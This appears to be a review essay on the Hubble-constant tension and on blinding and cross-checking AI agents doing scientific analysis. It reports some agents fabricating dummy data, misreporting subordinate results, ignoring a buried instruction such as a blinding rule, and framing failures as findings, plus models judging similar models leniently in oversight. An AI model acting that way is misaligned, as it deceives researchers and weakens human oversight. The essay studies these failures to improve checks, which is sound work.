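The result was 73.50 ± 0.81. The members compared it with 67.24 ± 0.35, which comes from combined microwave-background data from Planck and two ground-based telescopes. The two disagree by 7.1σ.

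The network then left out one method at a time. Removing the Cepheids or the red giants hardly changed H₀. Replacing the type Ia supernovae with methods that use whole galaxies changed it by less than 0.1, though the uncertainty doubled. So none of these methods alone is responsible for the high value, and the dispute between SH0ES and the Chicago–Carnegie programme is less likely to come simply from the choice between Cepheids and red giants.

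The experts already knew roughly what H₀ each method gave, so the vote was not blind. Someone who wanted a high value could have voted accordingly. The tests that leave methods out protect better against this, since they show that most such votes would have made little difference.

The network also wanted competing groups to agree on the method, and more than 90% of those invited accepted. Several declined or could not attend, and the organisers offered to let them contribute by video or email. If a group refused to take part in any form, the network still used its published data, so that the group's absence would not in itself raise or lower the result. But these groups had no say in which methods counted as reliable, which weakens the claim to a "community consensus" in the paper's subtitle.

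### Why the lenses cannot decide

The 2026 lens result lies between the two sides, so its distance from each depends on a different half of its error bar:

- The network's value is 2.4 higher. The combined uncertainty is √(2.4² + 0.81²), or 2.5, so the difference is about 1σ.
- The microwave-background value is 3.9 lower. The combined uncertainty is √(2.3² + 0.35²), or 2.3, so the difference is about 1.7σ.

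The lens measurements slightly favour the network's value over the microwave-background value. Assuming the errors follow a bell curve, a result of 71.1 would be a little more than twice as likely if the network's value is right as if the microwave-background value is. That difference is too small to persuade anyone who had good reasons to believe the microwave-background value.

In a companion letter, Birrer, Cappellari and colleagues (2026) combine the lens result with other measurements. They get a value 2.7σ from Planck's without a distance ladder, using the lenses, the ages of old star clusters and the orbits of water vapour in distant galaxies. A combination without supernovae gives a value 3.7σ from Planck's. These results show that the tension does not come only from SH0ES or from supernovae, but the letter covers just four of the many possible combinations.

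### New physics or a shared mistake?

The case for new physics is that the low and high values differ by far more than chance can explain, and that different methods support each. Several microwave-background telescopes give low values, as do galaxy surveys, which measure the sound horizon, the distance that sound waves travelled in the hot early universe. DESI galaxy survey data, combined with the theory of how the first nuclei formed, give 68.51 ± 0.58, which is 5.0σ below the network's value.

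If the measurements on both sides are right, the standard model must be incomplete. Theorists have proposed a burst of dark energy in the early universe, additional light particles, unknown interactions between neutrinos and changes to gravity. Many of these ideas raise the predicted H₀ by shrinking the sound horizon. When Birrer and colleagues used their 2026 lenses to set the scale of DESI's measurements, they found a sound horizon of 140.7 ± 4.3 megaparsecs, compared with Planck's 147.05 ± 0.3. A smaller sound horizon is consistent with such theories, but the difference is only 1.5σ and is largely the H₀ tension in another form.

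However, theorists have not agreed on a replacement for the standard model, and simple extensions of it do not fit Planck's data clearly better. Adding free parameters can also make a disagreement between data sets look like a discovery. When Birrer and colleagues combined their lens measurements with Planck's data and let the properties of dark energy vary, they obtained an H₀ of 78 and an exotic form of dark energy that differed from a cosmological constant by 2.3σ. They do not treat this as a measurement of dark energy, because it came from fitting one model to two data sets that disagree.

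The case for systematic error rests on what the direct measurements still share. Chen and Wang identify two open questions about the distance ladder. One is whether Cepheids, red giants and other stars give the same scale to better than 1%. The other is whether the nearby supernovae used for calibration match the distant ones, since their dust, surroundings or motions could differ. The network's tests limit how much either problem could matter on its own. The anchors are harder to replace, but the three main ones use unrelated geometric methods and agree on the brightness of Cepheids. A mistake would therefore have to affect several methods in the same direction and be much larger than their stated uncertainties. Such a mistake would be hard to make, though in the case of the missing reactor antineutrinos, a single calibration misled a whole field.

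In this argument, blinding addresses only whether analysts steered their results towards a value they expected. It makes such steering unlikely for the lens measurements. The evidence is weaker for the distance ladder, because Zhang and colleagues' reanalysis was too imprecise to test the tension itself. Blinding cannot reveal an incorrect galaxy profile, a faulty anchor or an incomplete cosmological model.

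More lenses could provide a stronger test. Two approved JWST programmes will increase the number of four-image quasars with detailed JWST images from 3 to 19 and the number with JWST spectra from 6 to 18. TDCOSMO expects the new data to reduce its uncertainty from 3.3% to 1.5%. A result of 73.5 would then be more than 5σ from the microwave-background value, but if the result were 71.1 again, it would still be less than 2σ from the network's value. The collaboration estimates its systematic errors at about 1%, which is negligible now but would matter at the lower uncertainty.

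## Hiding results from AI agents

Astronomers who measured the Hubble constant blind knew the two rival values but could not see which one their own analysis favoured. Researchers can hide a result from an AI agent in the same way, and can lock the data away more securely than most human teams do. But a language model may have learned the published answer during training, and locking the data away does not remove that knowledge.

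### A staged protocol for collider data

A system called Just Furnish Context is the most direct application of blind analysis to AI agents. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A user gives the system a short request and the location of the data. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then choose the cuts, estimate the backgrounds, fit the result and write it up. Five of the six main analyses used data from ALEPH, a detector at LEP, and the sixth used CMS data on Higgs bosons that decay into pairs of tau particles, which are heavier relatives of the electron.

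The agents approach the result in stages:

1. They write a strategy that defines the signal region and the quantity to hide.
2. They design the cuts and background estimates, then calculate an expected result from artificial data that match the prediction exactly. They also add false signals to check that the fit recovers them.
3. They run the whole analysis on a random 10% of the data in the signal region.
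4. They fill in a seven-point checklist, and the system stops.
5. A person reads the draft, the checklist and the 10% result, and then approves the unblinding, asks for changes or ends the analysis.
6. After approval, the agents analyse the full data and compare the answer with the two earlier ones.

The checklist covers the background model, the systematic uncertainties, the expected result, the recovery of false signals and any surprises in the 10% sample. It also requires approval from the system's reviewing agents and a draft that is ready to publish apart from the final numbers.

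In the Higgs measurement, the 10% sample probably revealed much of the final result, and a hidden offset would have concealed more. The agents measured the signal strength, which is the observed rate of these decays divided by the rate the Standard Model predicts. The final statistical uncertainty was 0.23 and the systematic uncertainty was 1.10. With a tenth of the data, the statistical uncertainty would be about √10 times larger, or 0.73, still below the systematic uncertainty. A systematic error shifts both samples similarly, so the partial result would roughly indicate the full one.

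### What the agents found

Moreno and colleagues compared nine of the agents' numbers with published reference values, and eight agreed to within two standard deviations. The table shows five of the nine.

| Quantity | Reference value | Agents' value | Difference | Agents' uncertainty compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z boson mass (GeV) | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | 91.164 ± 0.040 | −0.6σ | 13 times |
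| Z boson width (GeV) | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | 2.451 ± 0.012 | −3.4σ | 3 times |
| Number of light neutrino types | 2.984 ± 0.008 | 2.86 ± 0.17 | −0.7σ | 21 times |
| Strength of the strong force | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.106 ± 0.020 | −0.6σ | 22 times |
| Higgs signal strength | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 1.20 ± 1.13 | +0.2σ | 3 times |

Most of this agreement is easy to reach because the agents' error bars are so large. The Z width, which has one of the smallest error bars relative to its reference, is the value that disagrees. The agents traced the error in their write-up to a selection efficiency that changed with the collision energy.

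The Higgs value also changed after unblinding. The first fit to the full data gave 0.34 ± 1.20. It used a 35% uncertainty on the top-quark background, although the agent had already measured that background in a separate sample. When the agent connected that measurement to the fit, the result became 1.20 ± 1.13. Measuring a background is better than guessing its uncertainty, and Moreno and colleagues disclose the change, as Klein and Roodman ask. But the agent made the correction after a low result, in a measurement where physicists expect a value near 1. Nobody can tell whether it would have noticed the omission if the first fit had given 1.0. The first result did already agree with the published one, differing by only 0.5σ.

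Moreno and colleagues don't present these numbers as measurements. They examined only two of the analyses closely and want experts to reproduce every result independently. They report that the agents often diagnosed a fault correctly but didn't fix it. They also warn that an analysis with a subtle error may be more dangerous than no analysis, because it looks trustworthy.

### An instruction or a lock?

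The blinding in Just Furnish Context relies on a standing instruction that agents must never open the signal data before approval. Many human teams rely on a similar agreement not to look. The system stops and waits for a person, but this does not itself lock the files. An agent also runs the fit on the random 10% sample, so it can read the other 90% unless someone prepares the 10% sample separately.

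Instructing an agent not to look at the results is a weak safeguard. Moreno and colleagues found that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context. Their example is harmless, an agent that kept using the wrong kind of font size in its plots, but an agent could ignore a blinding rule in the same way.

In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex to repeat a published simulation study for CEPC, a proposed electron–positron collider. They told the agent not to use the published numbers as targets, but its first task was to read a local copy of the paper. They acknowledge that the test was "instruction-constrained rather than formally blinded". The agent reproduced four published values to within about 2%. Gao and colleagues had fixed the definitions before the formal comparison and did not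 retune anything afterwards. This rules out adjustment at the end, but the published values could still have influenced earlier steps.

Blinding would be easier to enforce on an agent than on a physicist, because an operator decides which files and websites the agent can reach. The agent could write a complete analysis program, which a separate computer could then run on the hidden data. The agent might miss a fault in the data it can't see, as can happen with a hidden signal box.

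Another group avoided the question by never reporting an observed result. In *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025) had agents maximise only the expected significance of a signal from Higgs bosons decaying into two photons. Their tests also show why hiding a result isn't enough without other checks. Of 657 trials with an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 175 failed, and in 23 of those the model had made up dummy data. They could catch such failures by comparing each output with a reference solution. A real measurement has no reference solution, and while the result is hidden, researchers can't spot an absurd value either.

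### When the agent may know the answer

Locking the new data does not hide published results from an agent. The mass of the Z boson appears in many papers and textbooks, so it is probably in the training data of any large language model. An agent can also come across published values while it works. The ALEPH agents could search 575 papers, conference reports and theses from that experiment. They needed these for the methods physicists had used to select events and estimate errors, but such documents also report results.

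Reproducing a known value is therefore a weak test. The agent may have analysed the data correctly, but it may also have remembered the answer or stopped looking for mistakes once the number seemed right. The low Z width suggests that the agents did not force every result to match. A small comparison, in which Moreno and colleagues repeated the Higgs analysis with two other models, suggests the same. An agent based on GPT-5.5 found a signal strength near or somewhat above the Standard Model value, while Claude Fable 5 found a negative one. Models that copied the published 1.01 would not have produced such different values. However, each model ran only once, and the uncertainties were so large that all the values were compatible.

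*Epistemic Blinding* (2026) describes a way to measure how much remembered facts influence a model's answers. Researchers give the model the same data twice, once with real names and once with the names hidden, and compare the answers. Hiding the names changed 16% of the top 20 predicted targets for cancer drugs and 35% of the top 20 companies in a ranking of shares by value. With the names visible, the model ranked famous entries higher and obscure ones with strong data lower. Both versions recovered the same number of previously validated drug targets, so the test shows that names influence the rankings but doesn't show which list is better.

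*JockeyBench* (2026) is a benchmark that asks agents to forecast horse races. Its main type of agent receives no calendar dates, and in some runs the researchers also disguised the names of the data fields. The method is also locked before forecasting, because the agent writes a program that makes the forecasts without the language model. A remembered winner would have to appear in the code, where people could find it. The researchers scanned the records of 431 runs and found no recalled result. Such a scan can't detect a memory that influenced a choice without appearing in the text, but it is much better evidence than an instruction not to remember.

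Hiding names from an AI agent is harder in particle physics, because an agent that doesn't know it is studying the Z boson can't choose sensible cuts for selecting events. Physicists could instead alter the data by a secret amount, as the Dark Energy Survey does, so that the value the agent remembers is no longer the right answer.

### Questions with no published answer

Agents can't recall a result that nobody has measured before. One of the ALEPH analyses produced what Moreno and colleagues believe is the first measurement of the Lund jet plane in electron–positron collisions. The Lund jet plane maps the angle and momentum of particles as they split off inside a jet. The agents found an average of 4.75 ± 0.22 primary splittings.

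Because there is no earlier value, the AI agent could not have remembered the answer, but physicists also cannot make the easiest check, which is to compare the new result with an old one. One of the largest uncertainties, about 3%, comes from the simulation used to correct for the detector's effects. Physicists would normally test such a correction with a different simulation, but only one simulated ALEPH sample includes the full detector. Moreno and colleagues therefore call the result a candidate for others to verify.

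With simulated data, evaluators can hide the true answer from an agent and still check its result. In *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), an agent develops an analysis, which the evaluators then freeze and run in isolation on many "sealed worlds", simulated data sets with different hidden true values. The method borrows from blind analysis and from tests with false signals.

Suppose the true signal strength is 0 in one world, 1 in another and 3 in a third. An analysis that drifts towards 1 would look good on real data but fail in the other two worlds. Using many worlds also tests the error bars. If the error bars are right, about 68 of 100 results should lie within one quoted uncertainty of the true value. If 95 do, the error bars are about twice as long as they should be. This test could show whether the long error bars from Just Furnish Context are justified, provided that the calibration and backgrounds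 also vary between worlds.

Sealed simulated worlds contain only the problems that their makers thought to include. The particles that LHCb misidentified as electrons came from many small backgrounds that the analysts had underestimated, and the faulty analysis would have scored well on a simulation that underestimated them too.

### Freezing an agent's plan

Researchers can also let an agent see its results but prevent it from changing the method to suit them. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this for brain imaging in *CONFIRM*. A language model turns a research question into a frozen analysis plan that a computer can read. For the question of whether the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, is smaller in people with Alzheimer's disease, the plan fixes:

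- the measurement, the two groups and the expected direction of the difference
- the factors to adjust for, including age, sex, scanner and scanning site
- one data set for the discovery and another for the replication
- the number of tests and the thresholds for passing.

Before anything reads the outcome data, the system calculates a cryptographic hash of the plan, a code that would change if anyone edited the plan. Ordinary programs, rather than the language model, then do the statistics and apply five "gates" that determine whether a claim passes.

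| Gate | A claim passes if |
|---|---|
| Search history | The effect is still significant after a correction for every test tried |
| Confounds | The analysis adjusts for any measured difference in site, scanner or software between the groups |
| Power | The study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect |
| Stability | At least 60% of reasonable alternative analyses agree |
| Replication | The effect appears again, in the same direction, in every replication data set |

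The user decides in advance whether a claim must pass two, three or all five gates. Wei and colleagues tested the system on 150 claims with a deliberate flaw. Four other methods, two of which used language models as judges, accepted between 23% and 38% of the claims. CONFIRM accepted at most 3%, and none when it applied all five gates. The judges did worst on claims comparing groups scanned mostly at different sites, where a difference between scanners can be mistaken for a difference between brains. A panel of three language-model reviewers accepted 79% of these claims, even though the evidence it was given included the link between site and group.

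This success is partly built into the test, because the gates were designed to catch most of the flaws. A harder test used 15 claims that the scientific literature does not support. With all five gates, CONFIRM accepted two of them (13%), as did the panel of reviewers and a simple filter for statistical significance. These numbers are too small to show that the methods are equally good, but they give no evidence that CONFIRM is better. The five gates also rejected 59% of a larger set of claims that the literature does support. Most of the rejected claims had failed to replicate in the available data, so some of the literature may be wrong.

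When Wei and colleagues let the system propose and test its own claims, it confirmed 74 of 289. They could retest 65 of these on held-out data, and only 16 passed all five gates again. Another 22 failed only the power gate, because of a fault in the new samples rather than in the claims. But 24 did not replicate, so freezing the plan and applying five gates did not ensure that a finding would hold up.

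A hash also proves less than blinding does, because it shows that nobody changed the plan but not that the plan's author didn't know the answer. GPT-5.5 proposed most of the questions in this test, using well-known collections of brain scans, and it may have read papers about the same patients.

### Registering experiments on AI agents

People who run experiments on AI agents face a related problem, because they can easily try many versions and publish only one. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) demonstrates this by testing language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis rule, some showed strong anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher could even pick three models that agreed and present them as a check on one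 another.

Vaccaro wants researchers to register their plans publicly before collecting data, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. On the proposed form, they would give the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings, the main outcome, the rules for discarding answers, and the number of prompts and models they tried beforehand. Anyone who wants to show that a finding holds across several models would have to list the models in advance and report them all.

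Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that the low cost is what makes a hidden search so easy. Vaccaro is right, but the low cost also makes registration easy to abuse, since researchers can run the experiment first and register it afterwards. Vaccaro's form asks them to declare that they haven't, and relies on the risk to their reputation to deter lying. In the muon g−2 experiment, outsiders kept the clock's setting secret, so the experiment did not have to rely on such a promise.

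Publishing the code does not solve this problem either, because it lets others repeat the version that worked but does not show them the versions the researchers abandoned.

### A test set is a signal region with a target

Machine-learning researchers use a form of blinding when they keep a test set away from a system during development and then use it to score the system. The test set serves the same purpose as the hidden signal region in a physics analysis. However, developers know in advance that they want a high score, whereas physicists are supposed to want the true value, whatever it is.

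Each look at the test set then becomes a chance to select a lucky result. Suppose that an agent creates 1,000 variants of a program. Each has a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors on a test of 1,000 items are independent. The standard deviation of each score is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.0126$$

or about 1.3 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 3.2σ above the mean. The best variant will therefore appear to be about 84% accurate, 4 points better than it is. On a new test it would on average fall back to 80%.

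| Variants tried | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average exaggeration, independent errors (points) | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Average exaggeration, correlation of 0.9 (points) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Real variants tend to fail on the same items, which makes the exaggeration smaller, as the last row shows. But even a one-point gain can look like progress, and an agent can easily try 1,000 variants. The same effect creates false bumps in a search over many masses.

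Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2015, in *The reusable holdout*. Developers can query the held-out data only through a program, which compares the answer from the training data with the answer from the held-out data. If the two are close, the program returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing new. If they differ, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added, but only a limited number of times. The method slows the leak of information only if developers have no other access to the held-out data.

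CONFIRM instead adjusts the significance threshold for every attempt the agent makes. After a claim fails, the language model may propose up to five revised plans in each of three rounds. If it proposes all 15 and the original plan declared one test, a revision that tests a single brain measure needs a p-value below 0.05/16, or about 0.003. In one such search, 70 revised plans passed every gate on the search data. When Wei and colleagues tested revisions on data that the search had not used, only 17% held up, so correcting for the number of attempts did not remove the need for new data.

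New data are easiest to provide when a computer can generate them, as *HEP-Ex-Bench* does with its sealed worlds. A fixed set of questions becomes a weaker test with use. Once public, the questions can also end up in the training data of later models, whose analyses are then not blind even at the start.

### Research without a signal region

Blinding is harder still when nobody knows in advance what the result will concern. After their agent repeated the published collider study, Gao and colleagues asked it whether the detector distorted the measurement and, if so, how. They did not give it a value to find or a list of possible causes. The agent tested several explanations and found that the largest distortion came from a cut that rejects muons close to other particles. Nobody could have hidden this answer beforehand, because nobody knew which cut or variable would matter.

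Gao and colleagues relied on other controls. They fixed the definitions and random seeds before evaluating a sample of 200,000 simulated collisions, and the agent could study those events but not replace them. A person had to approve every change to the main analysis. These controls prevented the agent from altering the evidence unnoticed, but the agent still looked for explanations and tested them in the same events. The large sample also reused the random seeds of an earlier development sample, so Gao and colleagues do not count it as an independent replication. Because the collisions are simulated, they could get one by generating new events with different seeds and rerunning the final tests.

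### Starting again with a fresh agent

Agents have a clear advantage over people because an operator can start a new copy that has never seen a result, while a physicist who has seen it can't forget it. In Just Furnish Context, each agent that carries out a task starts with no memory of earlier work, but it reads shared files, including a permanent log of decisions and failures. To get a blind agent after unblinding, the operator would have to restore these files to their earlier state and block access to anything written since.

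To help settle doubts about a change like the one in the Higgs fit, an operator could give ten fresh agents the files from before the unblinding and ask each to check the analysis. If most of them connected the top-quark measurement to the fit, the change would look like an ordinary correction. If none did, the low first result probably prompted it. The request would have to be neutral, because asking about the top-quark background would pass on a hint from someone who had seen the result. All ten agents might also remember the published value of 1.01 from training, so the test could remove the influence of the first fit but not that of the literature.

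## Using AI agents as independent checkers

Ten agents started fresh to check a result haven't seen one another's work, but they are copies of one language model and can all make a mistake that the model tends to make. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that the result is correct. Similarly, dozens of reactor antineutrino measurements agreed on a deficit because they were all compared with the same prediction.

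### What makes a second team independent

Physicists learn most from a second team that has its own instrument, data, code, people and interests, but few second teams have all five. The muon g−2 teams shared a detector, for example, and ATLAS and CMS share an accelerator. AI agents can be independent in some of these ways more easily than in others.

| What differs | Example from physics | With AI agents |
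|---|---|---|
| Instrument | CDF and D0 found the top quark with different detectors | A claim about one AI model may have no second instrument |
| Data | ANAIS and COSINE-100 each recorded their own events | Easy if a computer generates the data, impossible for an old archive |
| Code | Two teams analysed the muon experiment's magnetic field with separate software | Quick to rewrite, but the same model may repeat its mistake |
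| People | CDF and D0 had separate members | A model from another company, possibly with similar weaknesses |
| Interests | D0 had nothing to lose if CDF's supposed particle did not exist | One company may run both the agent and its checker |

Code is the easiest of these to replace, but new code may check only a small part of an analysis. The write-up of the Higgs measurement by Just Furnish Context, the agent system for collider data, reports that a second fitting program reproduced every fitted quantity. This agreement rules out many errors in the first program, but the second program used the same events, cuts and background estimates, so it could not reveal faults in them. It would also have reproduced the low first result of 0.34, because the fault was in the model the agents were fitting.

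### Seven agents on one model

Just Furnish Context has six reviewing agents and an arbiter, an agent that turns their findings into a decision. Moreno and colleagues based these roles on the internal review of a physics collaboration. The physics reviewer receives only the original request and the work under review, without the project's guidelines, checklists or earlier reviews, so that it judges the physics as an outside referee would. If the guidelines omit a source of error, this agent might still notice it.

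The critical reviewer does get the guidelines and checks the analysis against them line by line. It also compares the analysis with published ones and looks for anything a competing group would have that this analysis lacks. A third agent suggests improvements, and two more check the references and the layout.

The sixth reviewer runs programmed checks instead of judging plots by eye. It raises a red flag if, for example, an event count is negative, an efficiency is above 100% or a fit has not converged. The arbiter is not allowed to downgrade a red flag, so the analysis cannot continue until an agent fixes the problem. For other findings, the arbiter weighs the reviewers' arguments, then passes the work, sends it back or refers it to a person.

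All seven agents run on Claude Opus 4.8, as does the agent whose work they review. Separate roles and withheld documents change what each agent looks at, but not what the model learned in training. If the model learned something wrong about how a background behaves, the reviewers and the arbiter may all make the same mistake. The red flags depend less on the model's judgement, but they catch only impossible or extreme values, so they would probably miss an electron count that was 12% too high, like LHCb's.

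The first draft of the Lund jet plane analysis claimed that the data excluded standard simulations "at high significance". The reviewers traced this serious mistake to an oversimplified treatment of correlated errors, and the final version omits the claim. In the Higgs analysis, an agent replaced a faulty test that had made every fit look almost perfect. But the agents are poor at inspecting figures, and Moreno and colleagues admit that some of the figures left in the analyses are complete nonsense.

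These examples don't give a success rate. Moreno and colleagues list the reviewers' best catches together with points a person should examine further, so readers can't tell which errors only people found. A stronger test would be to plant known errors in several analyses and count how many the panel finds. Moreno and colleagues also point out that collaborations keep their internal reviews private. The models were therefore probably never trained on the objections an experienced reviewer would raise immediately.

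### How often do different models make the same mistakes?

An operator could instead ask another company's model to do the review, but studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this helps less than one might hope.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected from random choices. People would also match more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even if they came from different companies. An operator who picks the best available model as a checker may therefore pick one that shares many of the first model's mistakes.

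*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. It also found that models give higher marks to models that make similar mistakes. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, even though the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice test of the same kind of question and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%. A checker from the same family as the agent it reviews may therefore be too lenient.

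The errors also overlap when models vote as a panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 90.9% of the time.

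Kohli also tried better ways of counting the votes, which recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Across three sets of questions, the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones. The same calculation gave 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators, so people share mistakes too, but less than these models do.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models by asking them which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42 on average) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product labels for online shops, and found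 a larger difference. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

The formula for correlated averages converts these correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges.

| Panel | Average correlation ρ | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
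| Three leading models from three companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Six leading and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

On a second set of questions, the correlation between the three leading models was 0.60. Ten checkers with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones (10/(1 + 9 × 0.6)), and adding more checkers could never raise that above about 1.7.

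These figures describe how precisely the panel's average is known, not how often its majority is right. The chance that two checkers both miss an error is easier to interpret. If each is wrong with probability p, the chance that both are wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With an error rate of p = 0.08 and a correlation between errors of ρ = 0.56, roughly the values for the three leading models, two checkers are both wrong 4.8% of the time. If their errors were independent, this would be 0.6%. The second checker catches fewer than half of the first one's mistakes.

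Hossain and colleagues found that weaker models were a partial remedy. The average correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, so adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of independent votes the panel was worth. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. A weak model may be more useful for flagging a possible error than for voting on it, though these small models were wrong about a third of the time and would raise many false alarms.

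Hossain and colleagues found that changing the prompt did not reduce the errors their small models shared. This is a reason to doubt that separate roles make the agents in Just Furnish Context independent, though those agents also receive different documents.

All these studies used short tasks with a known answer, so the correlation could be higher or lower in a long analysis. One run by each of three models on the Higgs data is not enough to show which.

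Different models may also overlook the same possibilities. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 models from four providers for scientific hypotheses in two fields and found that their ideas were similar. They argue that an agent acting as critic only reorders ideas the underlying model has already produced. That may be too strong, because a critic can also run a new test and get an unexpected result. But if researchers ask several models what might have gone wrong with a measurement, the models may well suggest the same few causes.

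### Two unpublished research questions

Review by human experts avoids some of these shared errors. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. Because neither paper was public, the agents could not look up or remember the answers.

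The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering, including repairing failing computers and running hundreds of experiments. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents dropped the ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then presented the failures as findings.

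AI reviewers had seen many of the same faults. One agent could read only the finished paper and a conference review form, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It objected that the personality traits in one paper were hand-picked, and that six failed statistics in the other did not prove that no method could work. The human experts made almost the same objections but treated them as decisive, while the AI reviewer listed them among many minor ones. The two research agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a better design.

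The agents could also use outside reviewing programs, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Choosing among reviews after reading them can bias a team's result in the same way as choosing among analyses after seeing the values.

Checks by the same model worked better on simple questions of fact. In five cases, a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time by checking the work. A checker that compares a reported number with the record of an experiment doesn't need an independent view of the science.

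The two cases suggest that experts who have spent months on a question are valuable mainly because they can tell which faults matter. Ordinary peer review may not provide this judgment. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at a leading AI conference in which two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

But two rejected papers can't show whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. A proper test needs good papers as well. The experts were also co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already chosen their own approaches to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and also that some of their team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They have released most of the material so that others can judge it. A second run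 on the tabular question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same failings, so they are less likely to be a quirk of one model. That run doesn't show how agents would do on other questions, or how later models would do on these.

### Rivalry and the missing second instrument

Unlike a rival physicist, an agent has no reputation to lose. An operator can tell it to find faults, but it may then produce a long list of minor objections, as the AI reviewers did for Kirgis and colleagues.

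The relevant interests are those of the company that runs the agents. A company that runs both the producer and the checker gains when the check succeeds, and it can easily rerun a failed check until it passes. Publishing a record of every attempt would make this harder. A competitor or an outside institute would have more reason to find a mistake, but it should have to show that its check could have detected a real improvement, as D0 did with its simulated signal.

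A claim about machine learning may also lack an equivalent of a second detector. Suppose a company reports that a new training method improves its own private model. Outsiders can try the method on another model, but if it fails there, the company can answer that the models differ. DAMA could similarly answer the xenon experiments by saying that the detector materials differed, until other teams repeated its search with sodium iodide. Testing the company's claim directly requires access to the original model.

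### What agents make easier

Agents can repeat work much faster than people. An analysis in Just Furnish Context takes about ten hours on a subscription of roughly $200 a month, whereas a physicist may spend years on one. Open-ended research costs more (Kirgis and colleagues' study had budgets of $3,000), and expert reviewers still need days to judge it.

Agents can also hand over their exact code, data and random seeds, so a second agent can rerun the first one's program immediately, whereas the group that compared W-mass measurements had to reconstruct how each detector worked. But a rerun repeats any original mistakes, so it mainly shows that the record is complete. New data provide a better test. A machine-learning researcher can often get them by training a model again with different random seeds or writing new test questions, while physicists can no longer record collisions with ALEPH.

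For some mathematical claims, the second team can be replaced by a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. Bisht and colleagues note that it gives a result within seconds. It does not share a language model's errors, so a valid proof needs no vote among models. People must still check that the formal statement means what they intended. Few claims in natural science can be checked this way. In Bisht and colleagues' example, calculating whether a new material is stable takes hours and gives only an approximate answer, while making the material can take months.

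### Checking a claimed improvement in training

Suppose an agent claims that a change to a training method raises a model's test score by 3 points. The following procedure for checking this claim combines physicists' practices with what is known about shared errors in language models.

1. The first agent describes its method in writing, without its code or the size of the gain. A second agent writes its own program from the description. Moreno and colleagues propose mandatory re-implementation of key results, but the second program in their Higgs analysis tested only the fit.
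2. The second agent runs on a model from another family. Researchers have tested how much this reduces shared errors only on short tasks, with mixed results.
3. The second agent trains the original model again with new random seeds and uses new test questions. Tests on new data have already proved useful for AI-generated claims about brain scans, many of which failed them.
4. A separate program keeps the scores hidden until the second agent has fixed its method. Physicists have long used this kind of blinding, but its use here is a proposal.
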